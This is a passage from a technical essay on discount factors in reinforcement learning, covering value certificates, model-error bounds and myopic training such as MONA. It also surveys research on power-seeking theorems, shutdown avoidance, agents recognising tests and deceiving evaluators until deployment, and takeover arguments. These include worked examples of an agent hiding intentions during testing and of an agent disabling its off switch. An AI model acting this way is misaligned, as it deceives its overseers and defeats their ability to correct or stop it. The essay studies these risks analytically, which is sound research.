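The first inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The second uses f(x) ≤ x. The last line is a Bellman step from L for action a, and the best action from L does at least as well. For a minimising agent, the inequalities hold for every action.

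The method builds f by sorting the distinct values, together with 0 and 1. It multiplies each gap between neighbouring values by a factor slightly below one and rounds the result down to a fixed number of significant digits. Because the rounding is relative to the size of the gap, even a tiny gap needs only a few powers of two. The factors increase from left to right by more than rounding can take away, which keeps f convex. Without this increase, the method can fail. In a three-state example with values of 1/6, 2/3 and 1, rounding leaves the lower gap of 1/2 unchanged but reduces the upper gap of 1/3, so the slope falls and the middle state fails the test.

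Each lower bound is a sum of rounded gaps, and the number of gaps is at most one more than the number of states. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r in the same construction gives an upper bound. For a discounted game with ten states and an interval at most 1/128 wide, the formulas allow up to 233 powers of two per bound. The exponents can still be long, since the general limit on their length exceeds 3,500 binary digits with two actions per player and eight-bit probabilities and rewards.

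### What the complexity results mean

Asadi and Chatterjee conclude that approximating the value is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The previous best upper bound required the checker to use a solver for NP problems, and nobody knows a fast solver for all of these.

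A related result covers yes-or-no questions with a margin, such as whether a failure probability is above 2% or below 1%. If the true value lies between the two, either answer is acceptable. These questions are in NP ∩ coNP, which means that both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

None of this gives a fast way to find the certificates. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is a long-standing open problem, even for games in which the players take turns. Deciding whether the value is at least 1/2, without a margin, is harder still. It is as hard as deciding whether a short program of additions, subtractions and multiplications has a positive output, when that output may have exponentially many digits.

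The paper gives no implementation or benchmarks. The 2025 theory was machine-checked, whereas Asadi and Chatterjee report that they used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to check their proofs and that they verified all the content themselves.

### The horizon of a certified value

A certificate for γ = 1 − 2^(−2^B) with B = 10 concerns an effective horizon of 2^1024 steps, or about 1.8 × 10^308. No deployment lasts that long, and a value over such a horizon may be of little use to someone who plans to run a system for a year.

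For a deployment of T steps, the probability of failure within T steps is a more direct measure than the discounted value. A verifier can compute it without discounting by setting the estimate to zero in every working state and taking exactly T Bellman steps, because the estimate after k steps is the probability of failure within k steps. The machine with a hazard of 10^-6 has a failure probability of about 1% over 10,000 steps, although its discounted value at γ = 1 − 10^-9 is 0.999. The program that halted after one step correctly computed the probability of failure in a single step, but reported it as the result for the whole future.

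The amount of computation grows with T, but for a fixed policy, repeatedly squaring the matrix of transition probabilities reduces it. The first squaring gives the probabilities for two steps, the second gives those for four, and about 20 squarings cover a million steps.

### Errors in the model

A certificate proves a fact about the model, so its relevance to the real system depends on the accuracy of the transition probabilities. Suppose that in every state, for every action, the model and reality differ by at most d in total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of next states. Let the rewards be the same in both, and let v and w be the normalised values of some policy under the true probabilities P and the modelled probabilities Q. Then

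v − w = γ(P − Q)v + γQ(v − w)

The values in v lie between 0 and 1, so (P − Q)v is at most d in size. If e is the largest difference between v and w, then

e ≤ γd + γe, and therefore e ≤ γd/(1−γ)

This bound holds for every policy, so it also holds for the best achievable values. Asadi and Chatterjee prove a similar bound that also allows for errors in the rewards. They measure how far apart the probabilities are by summing the absolute differences, which gives twice the total variation distance.

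| γ | Error per step allowed for 1% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10^-4 |
| 0.999 | 10^-5 |
| 0.999999 | 10^-8 |
| 1 − 10^-9 | 10^-11 |

The bound is nearly tight. If a machine never fails in the model but its true hazard is 10^-8, the modelled value at γ = 0.999999 is 0 and the true value is about 0.0099.

For a deployment of T steps without discounting, the same argument bounds the error by Td. At T = 10,000, an accuracy of 1% requires d to be at most 10^-6, which is still demanding, but far less so than the 10^-11 needed at γ = 1 − 10^-9.

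The bound also explains one reason discounting is attractive for verification. Almagor and colleagues mention an earlier discounted logic whose designers wanted its verdicts to hold under small changes in the model. A low γ provides this stability, but it does so by giving little weight to the distant future, where the effects of small errors accumulate and late failures occur.

### Relative errors and impossible transitions

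A theorem Solan published in 2003 implies that γ can be raised without needing ever more accurate probabilities. The theorem applies to processes that are certain to end in one of several final states. If the model has N states in total and each of its transition probabilities is within a factor of 1 + η of the true one, the probability of ending in a given final state differs from its true value by at most 4Nη.

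Asadi and Chatterjee apply the theorem to discounted values by adding two final states, "success" and "no success". At every step the process stops with probability 1 − γ. When it stops, it ends in "success" with probability r, where r is the current reward, and otherwise in "no success". The overall probability of success equals the normalised discounted value. For a model with n states, the error is therefore at most 4(n+2)η, whatever γ is. With ten states, relative errors of at most about 0.02% are enough to guarantee an accuracy of 1%.

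They use both error bounds to shorten the strategies in their certificates. They first delete every action whose probability is below a threshold proportional to 1 − γ, which is safe by the absolute bound. Then they round the remaining probabilities to a fixed number of significant digits. Solan's theorem bounds the resulting error independently of γ.

A relative accuracy of 0.02% is hard to reach for very small probabilities. A hazard of 10^-6 would have to be correct to within about 2 × 10^-10. However, the theorem gives a worst-case bound, and the machine example is less sensitive to error. If the true hazard is 1.1 × 10^-6 instead of 10^-6, the value at γ = 0.999999 rises only from 0.50 to about 0.52.

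The theorem applies only if every transition with probability zero in the model also has probability zero in reality. Otherwise the relative error is infinite, and the bound places no limit on how wrong the model's results can be. A model with a hazard of zero can therefore be badly wrong even if the true hazard is tiny. The engineer must know exactly which transitions are impossible, for instance because a mechanical interlock prevents them. Observation alone can't establish this, since a transition that has never occurred in recorded runs may just be rare.

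### Further assumptions for an AI agent

The methods above need a finite list of states, each containing everything that affects what happens next. Such a list is harder to write for an AI agent than for a pump or a server. For an agent built on a language model, each state must include the text it has read and written, the files it can change and the condition of the systems it acts on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so the verifier would have to work with a much smaller summary of the state, such as whether a backup exists and whether the agent has permission to delete it.

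Two texts that fall into the same summary state may lead the agent to delete the backup with quite different probabilities, so one probability may not describe both. The engineer can instead give a range of probabilities and have the verifier use the worst value at every step. The resulting bound is valid if the range is correct, but it may be too loose to be useful.

Someone also has to label the failure states correctly. If they label a deleted database as a failure but not a silently corrupted one, a certified failure probability of 0.1% covers only deletion. The checker cannot detect the omission, because the certificate is correct for the given labels.

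A certificate for one policy applies only while the agent follows that policy. If the developer retrains the agent, changes its instructions or gives it a new tool, the transition probabilities may change, and the verifier needs a new model. The verifier can instead bound the failure probability over all policies. This bound still holds after retraining, and it covers agents that remember earlier steps, because for reachability no policy with memory can do worse than the worst memoryless policy. But it assumes that the model lists every action the agent can take. If the agent has permission to delete a database, the worst policy deletes it, so a useful bound requires limits on what the agent can do.

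## Theoretical arguments about short and long horizons in advanced agents

The arithmetic of discounting shows which choices an objective favours, but not which horizon is safer for a very capable agent. One view is that an agent must look far ahead to avoid late harm. The opposing view is that looking far ahead makes it worthwhile for an agent to deceive people, gather resources and resist shutdown. Both views rest on the fact that a long horizon makes distant consequences worth giving up reward for today.

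### The case for looking far ahead

An agent with a short horizon has no reason of its own to prevent a harm beyond the threshold delay, even if it predicts the harm perfectly. Its designers can attach an immediate penalty to actions that cause late harm, but only to actions they thought of in advance. In a situation nobody foresaw, the agent will avoid the harm only if its objective gives the harm some weight.

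A long horizon may also limit the damage from a badly chosen reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the reward wrongly. Even if they correct the reward immediately, the equipment stays broken. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. It produced cautious behaviour in simple grid worlds even when the auxiliary goals were random, because breaking things tends to interfere with many goals. The method measures the ability to pursue a goal by the future reward the agent could obtain, so with a very short horizon it would barely register the loss of that ability.

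### How a long horizon rewards resistance and deception

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and has a probability h = 1/10,000 per step of being permanently interrupted. Removing this risk raises its expected discounted return from 1/(1 − γ(1−h)) to 1/(1−γ). The gain is about 1 at γ = 0.99, 5,000 at γ = 0.9999 and 990,000 at γ = 0.999999. The calculation is the same for an explosion and for an operator pressing the off switch, although people want the agent to go to great lengths to prevent only the explosion.

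An increase in γ that makes an agent reject the earlier shortcut can also make it hide its intentions during a test, because in both cases the agent gives up an immediate gain for a better outcome later. Suppose an agent could gain 1 by misbehaving in a test, but if it behaves well, its developers will deploy it and it can gain 10,000 by misbehaving 1,000 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the later gain counts as only 0.43, so the agent misbehaves in the test and the developers notice. At γ = 0.999, it counts as about 3,677, so the agent behaves well until deployment.

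### The power-seeking theorems

These examples assume a particular reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions. They fix the states, actions and transition probabilities of a finite MDP and vary the reward of each state.

Consider an agent that can either shut down, and stay in the shutdown state forever, or walk through a corridor of d states to a choice of n rooms, where it can stay in whichever it likes. Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The normalised value of shutting down, counted from the next step, is the reward of the shutdown state. The value of continuing is a weighted average in which the corridor has weight 1 − γ^d and the best room has weight γ^d. Corridor rewards average 1/2, and the best of n rooms averages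 n/(n+1). Shutdown is therefore optimal with probability

1/2 − γ^d (n−1) / (2(n+1))

The table gives this probability for 99 rooms.

| γ | Corridor of 1 state | Corridor of 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 32% |
| 0.9999 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 1% | 1% |

As γ approaches 1, only the number of places where the agent can stay matters, and shutdown is one of 100. When the rooms are far away, an agent with a short horizon is indifferent on average between shutdown and survival, because the factor γ^d that gives little weight to late failures also gives little weight to the late benefits of survival.

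The theorems rest on a symmetry argument and do not require random rewards. If shutdown gives the best long-run average under some reward function, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of one of the rooms makes that room best, so the agent should continue. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own distinct counterpart that favours continuing. Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They prove that if the branch with more options contains a copy of the smaller branch, at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

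How much these arguments prove depends on γ. One result holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but it requires an exact copy, including the timing of every visit, and such symmetries are hard to satisfy, according to the paper. The corridor example fails this condition because the agent reaches the shutdown state in one step but needs d more steps to reach a room.

The result about shutdown covers only agents that maximise the long-run average reward, which the paper treats as the case γ = 1. This average depends only on where the agent ends up. The paper proves that, for any given state, these agents tend not to end up staying there, and shutdown usually means staying in a single state. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although most of them don't resemble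 the game's score.

The paper leaves the extension to γ just below one for future work. If every policy with the best average avoids shutdown under a given reward function, the extension follows from Blackwell's theorem, because all optimal policies avoid shutdown once γ is close enough to one. The extension is harder when policies tie. Suppose every state in the corridor example has reward 1 except one, which has reward 0. If the 0 falls in the corridor, shutdown is better at every γ between 0 and 1, and if it falls on the shutdown state, continuing is better. With 1,000 corridor states, shutdown is better in 1,000 rearrangements and continuing is better in one. This reverses the usual tendency, although the loss from walking through the corridor is tiny. Under the long-run average, those 1,000 cases become ties.

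The paper measures power as the average, over reward functions, of the best normalised value that an agent can obtain from the next step onwards. When rewards are uniformly distributed, power is 1/2 in the shutdown state and 2/3 in a state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state. Seeking power is not always optimal, even at γ = 1. In one example, an action leads to a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

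The claim that agents with γ near one tend to accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture. The theorems also assume a finite, fully observable MDP and an optimal policy, and Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner later extended the results to many other decision procedures, if changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes.

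The theory also gives a reason to favor foresight. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. A tendency to keep options open can thus protect both the vase and the agent's ability to keep running.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and a trained agent may pursue a goal other than its reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* accounts for both points by counting only training-compatible goals, those that fit the agent's behaviour in training. It then considers a new situation in which the agent can shut down or continue.

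Rewards in states that an agent never visited in training cannot affect its behaviour during training, so rearranging them gives another goal that is compatible with its training. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning gives a goal that favours avoiding shutdown, provided that the expected discounted number of visits to that state is above 1. This proves that if n states meet this condition, at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or about 91% for ten states.

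A higher discount factor γ allows more distant states to have a discounted visit count above 1. If the agent reaches a state after k steps and never leaves, this count is γ^(k−1)/(1−γ). It exceeds 1 for states up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99, and up to about 6,900 steps away at γ = 0.999.

This calculation assumes an agent collects the shutdown reward only once. In the 2019 model, the shutdown state gives its reward at every step, so no state more than one step away could match its discounted weight. The conclusion therefore depends as much on how a modeller represents shutdown as on the choice of γ.

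The paper lists six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training selects that goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- The states and actions are finite in number.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot reach any training state from the new situation.

Random selection is a strong assumption, because a training process may heavily favour some compatible goals over others. The exclusion of negative rewards also matters, because if every step after the new situation gave a negative reward, shutting down could be the best way to avoid them. The result requires a high discount factor in the learned goal, so a low γ in the training algorithm does not by itself rule it out.

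### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider reinforcement-learning agents that plan over long horizons far more effectively than people do. They argue that if people might at some point withhold reward from such an agent, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process, if it gets the chance. They extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general. In a Center for AI Policy interview with lead author Michael Cohen, recorded in September 2024, the host gave the paper's definition of these agents as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

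Cohen himself described the more formal argument of an earlier paper. It assumes that the agent

- forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do
- plans rationally under uncertainty, including by gathering information
- does not rule out in advance that interfering with the delivery of its reward could bring high reward
- can test such interference without great cost

Cohen argues that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably attempt a takeover if one could succeed. Even after setting its reward to the maximum, the agent would gain by making interruption less likely. It could always do more, because the probability of interruption never reaches zero. The horizon determines how much the agent gains from reducing that probability, as in the example of an agent removing a hazard.

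Cohen and colleagues claim that tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to reveal these tendencies. A realistic test of whether an agent would escape control has to offer it an opportunity to escape, which is dangerous if the opportunity is real. If the opportunity is fake, the test works only while the agent cannot tell. An agent that recognises the test and wants to be deployed has a strong incentive to pass. Cohen adds that years of success with less capable agents would therefore be weak evidence about agents that can recognise tests. This reasoning is convincing for an agent that has long-term goals and reliably recognises tests, but whether a given system has both properties is an empirical question.

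They propose to prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen suggested using lists of dangerous capabilities and estimates of the computing power needed to define the threshold. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people and relax the prohibition if researchers learned how to make the agents safe. He accepted that the rule would also stop some harmless systems. The exemption would not clearly cover language models trained first on human text and then with reinforcement learning. *Position* (2025) argues for basing regulation instead on the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously.

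### From shutdown avoidance to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but disputes that agents would therefore seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

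Thorstad argues that the 2019 theorems suggest, at most, that an agent already pursuing a harmful goal would resist shutdown. Power in these theorems means the ability to achieve goals, which an agent devoted to saving whales would also want. Keeping options open also does not clearly require disempowering people. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

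His most original objection uses an environment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, going to Dreamland is then optimal for most reward functions. In the example with 99 rooms, replacing shutdown with 9,900 dream states would make Dreamland the best choice for about 99% of random reward functions as γ approaches 1. If this result is meaningful, designers have an easy safeguard. But if it is meaningless because a sensible agent would value all the dream states alike, then counting states does not show that agents avoid shutdown either.

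Thorstad also objects that counting rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. Someone who assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady and −100 to robbing her could mathematically have had these values swapped, but that was unlikely. Similarly, he expects a very intelligent agent with reasonably good training to learn better values than a random rearrangement would give it.

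These objections seriously weaken the counting argument. Dreamland shows that the proportion of reward functions that favour shutdown depends on how finely a modeller divides the states. Thorstad treats shutdown avoidance as following from the theorem at every γ, and mentions the average-reward result only in a footnote. The corridor example shows that this overstates what Turner and colleagues proved, but correcting it would strengthen his case.

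The earlier work offers some replies. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to choose good rewards, but warned that this may be hard. The 2023 extension partly answers the objection about arbitrary values by counting only training-compatible goals, although it still assumes a random choice among them. Cohen's argument does not depend on such a count. An agent that cares only about collecting stamps gets no stamps in any dream state, so adding more such states would not make it seek them out.

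Thorstad also points to language models' moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused, giving moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the problem in conversation, but Turner had already stressed that knowing what people want is different from acting on it. One answer in a chat is also weak evidence about what an agent would do after extensive training towards a long-term reward.

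### Myopic training as a remedy

If a long horizon makes deception and resistance worthwhile for an agent, developers could train agents to care only about the near future. Cohen described one such design, Boxed Myopic AI, to the Center for AI Policy. The agent talks to a person in a sealed room and is rewarded only for what happens during the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect the reward it is trying to maximise. It may understand the outside world well, but it has no incentive to change it.

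*Open Problems with Myopia* uses a button to illustrate the appeal and the drawback of myopic agents. Pressing the button gives an agent 1 reward in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent presses it because it considers only the current episode's reward. The post treats this as the desirable behaviour, because an agent that gives up reward now for more reward later could also behave well in training to gain an advantage after deployment. But an agent that presses in each of 1,000 episodes ends up with a total reward of −8,990, whereas an agent that never presses ends up with 0.

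Myopic training may not produce a myopic system. *Non-myopia stories* describes several ways this could happen, using an imaginary agent that earns reward for the stamps it collects each day. The goal "maximise stamps" is simpler than "maximise stamps until 11:59 pm today", so training might favour it. A language model might imitate a person with long-term plans. A misaligned agent might get more reward in training if it came to care about the future, because it would then behave well to protect its goals from modification.

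Selection across episodes can also produce non-myopic behaviour. Suppose developers train 100 stamp collectors, each rewarded only for the current day, and every 50 days replace the worst half with copies of the best. The daily training favours short-sighted behaviour, but the copying favours whatever collects the most stamps over 50 days. *Non-myopia stories* reports that Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer selection process of this kind sometimes led to non-myopic behaviour, and that they also found such behaviour in a simple learning algorithm without this process. Developers who repeatedly adjust their training methods and keep the best results may create a weaker version of the same pressure.

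Even an agent with purely short-term goals may act as if it cared about the future. Suppose pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 but takes 10 from its successor. If the agent believes that its predecessors reason as it does, it may refrain from pressing, because its predecessor then probably refrained too. It gives up 1 but avoids a loss of 10, so it ends up 9 better off than if both had pressed. Training that rewards each episode separately would tend to remove this behaviour when it lowers immediate reward, but only while training continues. A short horizon alone also doesn't make an agent safe, because the agent can pursue a bad goal within that horizon.

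A short horizon may also make an agent less useful. Cohen acknowledged that his boxed agent could not interact rapidly with the economy. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a related difficulty for agents that seek a supervisor's approval. Suppose an agent plans to write a novel containing propaganda for AI. Reading the propaganda may persuade the supervisor to approve the plan, but without reading it they cannot judge the novel's effects properly. A supervisor who rejects everything they can't assess will limit the agent to actions with obvious, immediate benefits.

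### When a longer horizon helps

Whether a longer horizon reduces harm depends on whether the reward includes the harm. Suppose an agent that runs a factory can choose once among three options:

- Operate carefully, with a reward of 0 and no harm.
- Skip treating a batch of waste, which saves 1 now but causes 10,000 of damage to a nearby town at step 1,000.
- Build a production line that bypasses the pollution monitor, which costs 1 now, earns 200 at step 500 and causes 1,000,000 of damage at step 1,000.

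The table shows which option has the highest discounted value.

| | Damage not in the reward | Damage in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | Skips treatment (value 1.0); damage 10,000 | Skips treatment (value 0.57); damage 10,000 |
| γ = 0.999 | Builds the line (value 120); damage 1,000,000 | Operates carefully (value 0); no damage |

Raising γ prevents the damage if the reward includes it. If the reward leaves it out, raising γ makes the damage 100 times worse, because the agent then gives later rewards enough weight to invest in a more profitable and more harmful plan. At γ = 0.99, including the damage in the reward doesn't change the agent's choice, as with the earlier shortcut.

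The reward usually includes some harms and not others. If designers include pollution but give no weight to their own ability to switch off the agent, a longer horizon may lead the agent to protect the town and disable the switch. The case for foresight over myopia is therefore strongest when designers can identify and measure the important late harms, and weakest when they cannot.

### Far-sighted judges and short-sighted agents

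The two views are partly compatible because an agent and the people who judge it can have different horizons. People can judge a short-horizon agent by an undiscounted measure, such as its failure probability over the whole deployment. They can also build this judgement into the agent's immediate reward. If an overseer of the factory sums the expected consequences without discounting, the three options score 0, −9,999 and −999,801. An agent that maximises only its immediate score will then operate carefully, even if it gives no weight to what happens at step 1,000. The training method MONA combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted human approval in this way.

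This arrangement relies on the overseer to foresee the harm. If the overseer doesn't know about the leak, the agent has no reason to report it. The agent may also learn to predict the overseer's forecasts and choose plans for their expected long-term effects. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of a programming agent whose judge estimates how many users a new feature will attract. The agent learns to make the same estimate and so comes to optimise for long-term growth, although its training rewards only one feature at a time.

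Long-term evaluation can select for agents with longer horizons. If developers repeatedly train short-sighted agents and keep the ones with the best year-long results, they select for whatever produces those results, which may include concern for the distant future. A single evaluation before deployment creates much less of this selection pressure.

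## Experiments that vary the discount factor or the horizon

The calculations so far assume that training finds the best policy for the chosen objective. It often doesn't, and how far it falls short depends on the discount factor. Training with γ close to one can therefore produce a worse agent even when it makes the objective better.

### Long tasks and noisy returns

Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, studied this problem with a simulated robot that steers between zones on a floor for up to 2,000 steps. In PointTSP, the robot must visit 15 zones as quickly as it can, earning a reward of 1 for each new zone and a bonus for finishing early. TimedTSP gives each zone a deadline and ends the episode when the robot misses one. In ColourMatch, each visit changes a zone's colour, and the robot has to make six zones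 match.

In one experiment, agents were trained on three tasks with the PPO algorithm at γ = 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, and all were judged by their undiscounted return. Training with γ = 1 matches that measure exactly, but lower discount factors gave better final results on all three tasks.

They attribute the result to noise in the returns. PPO estimates the average return from each state and uses the estimate to judge whether an action went better or worse than expected. When Li and colleagues ran a fixed policy 20 times from the same starting state, the variance of the undiscounted return rose steeply with episode length, while the variance at γ = 0.99 stayed fairly low. In a simple model where each step's reward varies independently with variance σ², the return over 2,000 steps has variance 2,000σ² without discounting and about 50σ² at γ = 0.99.

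To test the explanation, the paper changed PPO so that it also estimates the spread of the returns and updates more cautiously where the spread is large. With this change, PPO at γ = 1 matched or beat discounted PPO on every task, although it generally needed more data. So ordinary PPO's poor results at γ = 1 were partly due to a weakness in the algorithm.

Discounting also hurt performance in TimedTSP. In one layout, two zones were close to their deadlines at the start. The agents trained with γ = 1 went to those two first, while most runs with γ = 0.99 went to the nearest zone and soon failed. The table gives average returns over 500 runs, measured both ways.

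| Agent on TimedTSP | Return at γ = 0.99 | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained with γ = 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| Modified PPO, trained with γ = 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Hierarchical agent, trained with γ = 1 | 0.91 | 21.95 |

Of the three agents, the one trained with discounting scores best on the discounted measure and worst on the undiscounted one. The hierarchical agent has one policy that picks the next zone and another that drives there. It scored best on the undiscounted measure, but only because the researchers had built in zones as the units for planning. General-purpose hierarchical methods, which had to find such units themselves, did not improve results in the same way.

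A similar limit appeared four years later in NetHack, a dungeon game that takes successful human players 10,000 to 100,000 turns on average. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, rewarded agents for revealing new parts of the map. They trained agents for 8 billion steps at each of several discount factors, with five random seeds. PPO's returns rose with γ up to 0.9995 and collapsed above it. At 0.9995 the effective horizon is 2,000 steps, and a reward 10,000 steps away has less than 1% of its weight. (Steps and turns don't match exactly, because the agent can wait for 99 turns with three key presses.)

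Matthews and colleagues also trained a hierarchical agent. Its controller chooses a mix of up to five rewards, such as those for eating or finding better armour, and a second policy pursues that mix for up to 128 steps. They varied the controller's γ and kept the second policy's at 0.999. The results hardly changed, and the agent still outperformed PPO at 0.9995 when the controller's γ was close to 0.99. They conclude that the hierarchy helps mainly with exploration. The agent's ability to perform well with a high γ is therefore little evidence that it takes distant losses into account.

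They call the growing variance of return estimates only the "likely" cause of PPO's collapse and did not test it separately. The 2022 experiment makes this explanation more plausible, because a change meant to address the variance largely removed the problem.

Rare, severe failures make the noise much worse. The earlier shortcut has a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000, so the expected loss is 10,000 but the standard deviation is about 99,500. Measuring the expected loss to within 10% therefore takes about 9,900 runs, and a batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Discounting doesn't make the loss easier to measure, because it multiplies the expected loss and the standard deviation by the same γ^T. It only keeps the loss from obscuring the other rewards. The objective that gives substantial weight to late failures may therefore be the one that training optimises worst, at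 least with algorithms that don't address the variance.

### Discounting in language-model training

Researchers have also used discounting to make language models reason more briefly. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics problems for which a program checks the final answer. If the model uses K tokens of reasoning, its reward is

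γ^K × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) + a reward for correct formatting

The discount applies only to the reward for correctness and counts only reasoning tokens. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on one test by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, partly because the model began to drop zeros from long numbers.

The theory behind the method uses Blackwell optimality. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average number of steps in successful runs. For γ near one, the discounted value is approximately

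p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

As γ approaches one, the term with L vanishes, so policies rank by accuracy first and by length only when their accuracy is equal. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers.

A lower γ can favor shorter answers over more accurate ones. Suppose one policy answers in 200 tokens and is right 90% of the time, and another takes 400 tokens and is right 95% of the time. The second has the higher discounted value only if γ^200 exceeds 0.90/0.95, which requires γ above about 0.99973, or an effective horizon longer than about 3,700 tokens.

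Ayoub and colleagues adapt Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound on the Blackwell discount factor to this setting, but the bound grows with the number of states, and here every possible text is a state. For realistic vocabularies and lengths, a γ that satisfies the bound would be 0.999…9, where the number of nines has thousands of digits. In practice they find γ by trial, lowering it until training accuracy begins to fall below that of the undiscounted model. Among the values that match the undiscounted model's accuracy, they keep the one that gives the shortest answers.

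| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Mean tokens, γ = 1 | Mean tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

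On GSM8K and MATH, answers became 13% to 22% shorter while accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Two larger models, each tested on four harder sets, gave answers 14% to 43% shorter. Their accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell slightly in two. The largest accuracy gains come from small tests. AIME has 30 problems a year, so Phi-4's improvement amounts to fewer than two problems. The selection rule also favours settings that preserve accuracy. The results therefore show that a suitable γ existed for each model, but not that every γ near one is suitable. In a separate sweep with a smaller model, lower values of γ reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy.

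These tasks have no negative rewards, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the discount only penalises delay. If a wrong answer earned −1 instead, the same formula would penalise slow failures less than quick ones. At γ = 0.999, an error after 1,000 reasoning tokens would earn −0.37, and a model that was likely to be wrong would increase its expected return by reasoning for longer.

### Discount factors in published recipes

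Published recipes for language models vary in both γ and episode length. *ProCredit*, described earlier, trains agents over many turns with γ = 1. Ayoub and colleagues also use γ = 1 for their baseline, with answers limited to 786, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens depending on the dataset. They explain how to search for γ for their discounted models, but don't state the values used for their main results. They also note that verl, ByteDance's training library, discounts formatting rewards along with correctness, so the same γ can produce different objectives in different software.

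In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained language models on episodes of only two steps, with up to 4,096 tokens of output per step in a coding task. They give the learning rates and batch size but withhold other details of the training procedure as proprietary. None of these papers states which settings companies use for commercial agents that work for hours. Readers would also learn little from a reported γ of 1 for such an agent unless the developer gave the episode length.

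### MONA and one-step optimisation

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. In ordinary training, a later reward reinforces the earlier steps that made it possible. MONA cuts each episode into single steps and trains the agent to maximise, at each step, only

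immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

Optimising one step at a time is equivalent to setting γ to 0, but MONA differs from lowering γ in two ways. First, the overseer's approval supplies the foresight that a low γ removes, so the agent can still learn to prepare for later steps if the overseer sees why the preparation is useful. Second, later rewards have exactly zero weight, whereas under a moderate discount their weight depends on how soon they arrive. For example, at γ = 0.9, an honest strategy with a reward of 1 at step 5 is worth 0.59, and a hack with rewards of 1 at steps 12 and 20 is worth 0.40, so discounting prevents the hack. But if the agent finds a faster version of the hack, with the same rewards at steps 8 and 11, that version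 is worth 0.74, more than the honest strategy. In a two-step episode, the second reward keeps 90% of its weight at γ = 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, with the same rewards for both methods.

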